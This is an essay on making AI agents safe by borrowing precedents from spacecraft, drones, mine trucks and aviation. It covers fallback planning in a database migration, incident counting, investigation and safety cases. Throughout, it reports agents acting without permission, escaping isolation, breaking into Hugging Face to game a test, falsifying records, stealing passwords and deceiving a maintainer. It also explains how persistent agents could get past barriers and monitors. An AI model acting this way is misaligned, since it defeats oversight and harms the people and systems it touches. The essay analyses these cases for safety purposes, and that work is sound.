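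Similar failures appear in *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026), which collects 487 public records of agent-related events disclosed since 2022. In 92 of them a system failed with no attacker involved, and 87 of those failures caused real harm. The registry includes physical machines, which could account for as many as 46 of the 92. The paper also found that an attacker triggers all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a well-known security test for agents. An agent could therefore pass the whole test and still do what the PocketOS agent did.

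Developers now test AI agents for unsafe behavior to some extent. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report on why OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI found this before release, whereas the Air Force did not catch the problem with its taxi-speed rule in advance.

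### A database move without a supervisor

To see how the older fallbacks would work for an agent, suppose an online shop is moving a million customer records to a new database. A coding agent moves 100,000 records an hour, copying them in batches, checking each batch and then deleting it from the old database. The website reads the old database until the move is complete, then switches to the new one. The agent starts at 5 p.m. At 11 p.m., with 600,000 records moved, the supervisor loses internet access until 7 a.m. Through the night, 125 customers an hour try to log in.

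Before any fallback can start, something has to detect that the supervisor is gone. A drone or a truck can detect a missing signal. An agent whose user has approved all its actions in advance may receive no message for hours when everything is normal, so it can't infer from silence that the supervisor is gone. A countdown that restarts with each message from the supervisor, like Cassini's command-loss timer, would solve this. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI has proposed pausing a training run automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This is narrower than Cassini's timer because it works only if a monitor has raised an alert, whereas the timer ran even when every monitor showed normal readings.

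The table shows what each fallback would leave behind.

| Fallback | Precedent | Records at 7 a.m. | Failed logins overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Haul truck without a network | 400,000 in the old database, 600,000 in the new | 600 |
| Return to the starting point | Drone flying back to base | All in the old database | 225 |
| Continue the plan | Spacecraft in a critical event | All in the new database | 400 |

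If the agent stops, 60% of customers cannot log in for eight hours, which causes 0.6 × 125 × 8 = 600 failed logins. If it returns, the share who cannot log in falls steadily from 60% to zero over six hours. The average is 30%, so 0.3 × 125 × 6 = 225 logins fail. If it continues, the share rises from 60% to 100% over four hours, before the website switches over. The average is 80%, so 0.8 × 125 × 4 = 400 logins fail.

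Stopping is the simplest fallback, but here it does the most damage and leaves the supervisor with hours of work still to do. Some customers might also open new accounts, which staff would later have to merge with the old ones.

The better of the other two depends on when the connection fails. If x is the share of records already moved, T the length of the whole move in hours and n the number of logins per hour, then

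failures if the agent returns = n × T × x² / 2

failures if it continues = n × T × (1 − x²) / 2.

These are equal when x² is one half, or x is about 0.71. Going back is better before that point, and finishing is better after it.

The arithmetic assumes that the agent has made no mistakes. If it cut long addresses short when copying the records and then deleted the originals, copying the records back would return the shortened addresses. A backup from 5 p.m. would have the full addresses but not the accounts customers opened that evening, and it would be no help if the agent could delete it, as at PocketOS. If the agent had also emailed each of the 600,000 customers whose records it moved, no fallback could recall the emails.

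If the agent continued instead, an error in the copying would spread to the remaining 400,000 records. And if the new database rejected the agent's login at 1 a.m., the agent would be in much the same position as the one at PocketOS. Cassini could safely resume an interrupted critical sequence because engineers had written the sequence. The shop could approximate that by letting the agent continue only with steps the supervisor had approved, and only until something unexpected happened.

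A rejected login while the supervisor was offline would be two failures at once, which written procedures rarely cover. In *From Space to Street*, a NASA talk on what deep-space missions can teach engineers elsewhere, Vera (2025) describes the response procedures for crewed spaceflight as "one failure deep". When a problem goes beyond them, flight controllers consider how soon it will take effect, what the next-worst outcome would be, whether several faults share a cause and what else would confirm the diagnosis. About 70 controllers do this work across three daily shifts, whereas the shop had one supervisor, who was offline.

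A better plan would have the agent copy every record without deleting any, and keep the website on the old database until a person approved the switch. The agent could then stop at any point during the copying without causing failed logins, although customers who changed their details in that time would need their records copied again. Only the switch would remain risky. It takes seconds, and programmers can build it to happen either completely or not at all. The shop would have a safe state for nearly the whole job, which JPL could not arrange for Cassini in orbit around Saturn.

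### Copies and missing counts

The Shadow's pending command and the truck restart of December 2019 each affected two machines. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in, and they shared what they learned and had the same flaws. A second copy of a model is also a poor backup, because it is likely to misjudge the same situations as the first.

The same concern applies to monitoring. OpenAI uses automated investigators to examine what its models do, and it expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defense against other models, according to Help Net Security. A model that monitors a closely related one may overlook the same things. Intuitive Machines bought its second set of range finders from a different supplier for a similar reason.

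Copies also make accidents harder to count. The Air Force counts each aircraft it loses. Sidhu and colleagues say it is an open problem whether harm from many deployments of one model should count as one incident or many. Kumar and colleagues count a whole campaign as one record. The Hugging Face break-in could count as one accident or about 700, depending on the method.

The lack of exposure figures is a bigger problem, and Kumar and colleagues state that their registry cannot supply them. Among their 336 records of generative AI systems that took an action, real harm occurred in 8% of those where a person approved each step and 54% of those where the system was fully autonomous. Without exposure figures, these percentages do not establish that full autonomy is about seven times as dangerous.

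Suppose instead that both kinds of agent do the same amount of work and cause 20 harmful accidents each. Security researchers have also published harmless demonstrations of attacks, 230 on the supervised kind and only 17 on the autonomous kind. The harmful shares are again 20 / 250 = 8% and 20 / 37 = 54%, although the two kinds are equally dangerous. These counts are invented, but Kumar and colleagues warn of this effect. Their supervised group has only two records from attacks or accidents in actual use, and their fully autonomous group has 33.

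Developers hold much of the missing data. Anthropic has published the average weekly hours per Claude Code user. Multiplying that by the number of users would give total hours, at least a rough measure of exposure. OpenAI could publish how often Control Room stops a job. Those stops would be the nearest equivalent to a spacecraft's entries into safe mode, and would include cases that ended without harm. So far OpenAI has given no figures for stops or false alarms, according to CIOL.

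Near-miss reports would be less useful for estimating how often problems occur, but they are good at revealing hazards before someone is hurt. NASA's voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected them for decades, and NASA says they cannot establish how common a problem is. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

### Who investigates

Most investigators of AI agents have worked for the organization whose agents failed, or with its permission. The NEAR board had much the same weakness. No independent body like the NTSB has published an investigation of the 2026 incidents.

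New laws require some reports, mostly of harm that has already happened. Sidhu and colleagues explain that California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the definition requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe, but one clause also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so whether it counted would probably have depended on that clause and the records that agents falsified.

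*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that governments should build the capacity to investigate agents, as they have in aviation and finance, and should require companies to keep the evidence. Investigators would need the agent's activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and information about its tools. OpenAI now recommends storing transcripts where nobody can alter them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. That would keep agents from falsifying their records, though the company would still decide who may read them.

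### Whether the precedents understate the risk

No haul truck looks for a way around its limits. A gap in a mine's boundary matters only if a truck happens to drive through it, whereas an agent that keeps trying may find one. If each attempt to get past a barrier has a chance g of success, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − g)^N.

If g is 1 in 10,000, a single attempt will almost certainly fail. But if 1,200 agents each make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. Real attempts are not independent, because the agents all face the same barrier, which may have no gap. If it does have one, an agent that finds it can tell the others. OpenAI makes a related point that a single model's persistence on long tasks gives it more opportunities for unwanted actions.

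Space engineers mostly dismissed the fear that autonomous software would get out of control. In 2011, Frost listed the image of software "ready to run amok" among the perceptions slowing the use of autonomy on spacecraft, and replied, "Sorry, but we're just not there yet!" That reply was reasonable for planners like Remote Agent, which worked from rules that engineers could read, but it doesn't apply to agents that broke into Hugging Face to learn how a test scored them.

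One reply is that people can set limits that the agent cannot change. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to escape, so that its engineers can find gaps first. This tests an agent better than anything in the older record, because the tester is as inventive as the agent. But OpenAI had announced tighter network restrictions and continuous security testing a month before the September escape. The isolation also ends when a model goes into use. OpenAI says its employees can then give the model access to the wider internet, Slack and code repositories.

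Goal-seeking is a reason to apply the lesson of DART and Nogales more strictly, because an agent can disable any safeguard within its reach even without a fault. Goal-seeking also weakens the lessons that depend on predictable behavior, such as how far to trust a few hundred simulated runs.

### Whether they overstate it

Software has advantages that aircraft and trucks lack. OpenAI later disclosed that it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape. The Air Force could have grounded its Predators, but it could not have simply halted those already in flight. Developers can also replay an accident. Business Today reports that OpenAI ran its new monitors on the recorded activity from July, and that they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolation. NEAR's investigators had no complete recording. Developers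 can also send a correction to every copy of an agent at once.

Each of these advantages has limits. OpenAI built the monitors with hindsight, and the recorded agents might have written their reasoning differently had they known about them. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognize that they are being tested.

Developers can restore data only on systems that they control and have backed up independently. Restoring data could not make the passwords that Anthropic's models stole secret again, or undo an AISI agent's deception of a maintainer.

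A company that can pause may not do so. OpenAI says its halt hurt its competitive position, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. SOHO's team could also have waited, but hurried because of its schedule. The argument that the precedents overstate the risk is therefore strong for the agent itself and its developer's own servers, but weak for everything the agent changes elsewhere, where most of the harm in 2026 occurred.

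### Borrowing the safety case

The safety case is the most direct attempt to apply older industries' methods to AI agents. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". On 29 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies write one before frontier reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on tasks. Several senior managers would review it, and each could veto the training run, according to IT之家.

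OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity. Raj reports that by early November, six weeks later, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job that runs agents. That left little time to solve the problem it had described, so these safety cases are probably much less thorough than an aircraft maker's.

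The requirement still means that the people who want a run must first explain why it is safe. Without it, a run goes ahead unless someone objects, which is roughly how Wilpinjong came to operate without collision avoidance.

thezvi supports the proposal and thinks that following all of it would be a great improvement, but doubts that it would add up to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One worry is that the guidelines work by listing known dangers. Another is that they do not count an attempted violation as an incident if something prevented it. The same post quotes a harsher critic, Sean Heelan, who argues that a company should train this way only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems. If that is difficult, Heelan writes, the difficulty is the laboratory's problem.

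The older record also gives a reason for caution, which has more to do with evidence than with lists. Engineers had adapted the simulation of Lewis's safe mode from a different satellite's, and a reviewer could still have approved a well-organized safety case based on it.

The definition's last words, "in a given context", are also hard to satisfy for an agent, because its context is harder to specify than the roads in a mine. OpenAI's guidelines avoid part of this difficulty by covering only training, so they would not have applied to a customer's agent like the one at PocketOS.

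In a proposal reported on 1 December 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that companies should have to show adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set capability limit. OpenAI would base the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. Such a score indicates how capable a model is, but not the conditions in which it is safe to use. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture the gains models make by reasoning step by step. OpenAI does not say how anyone would enforce the limits, and outsiders cannot check its published perplexity values because they come from internal code.
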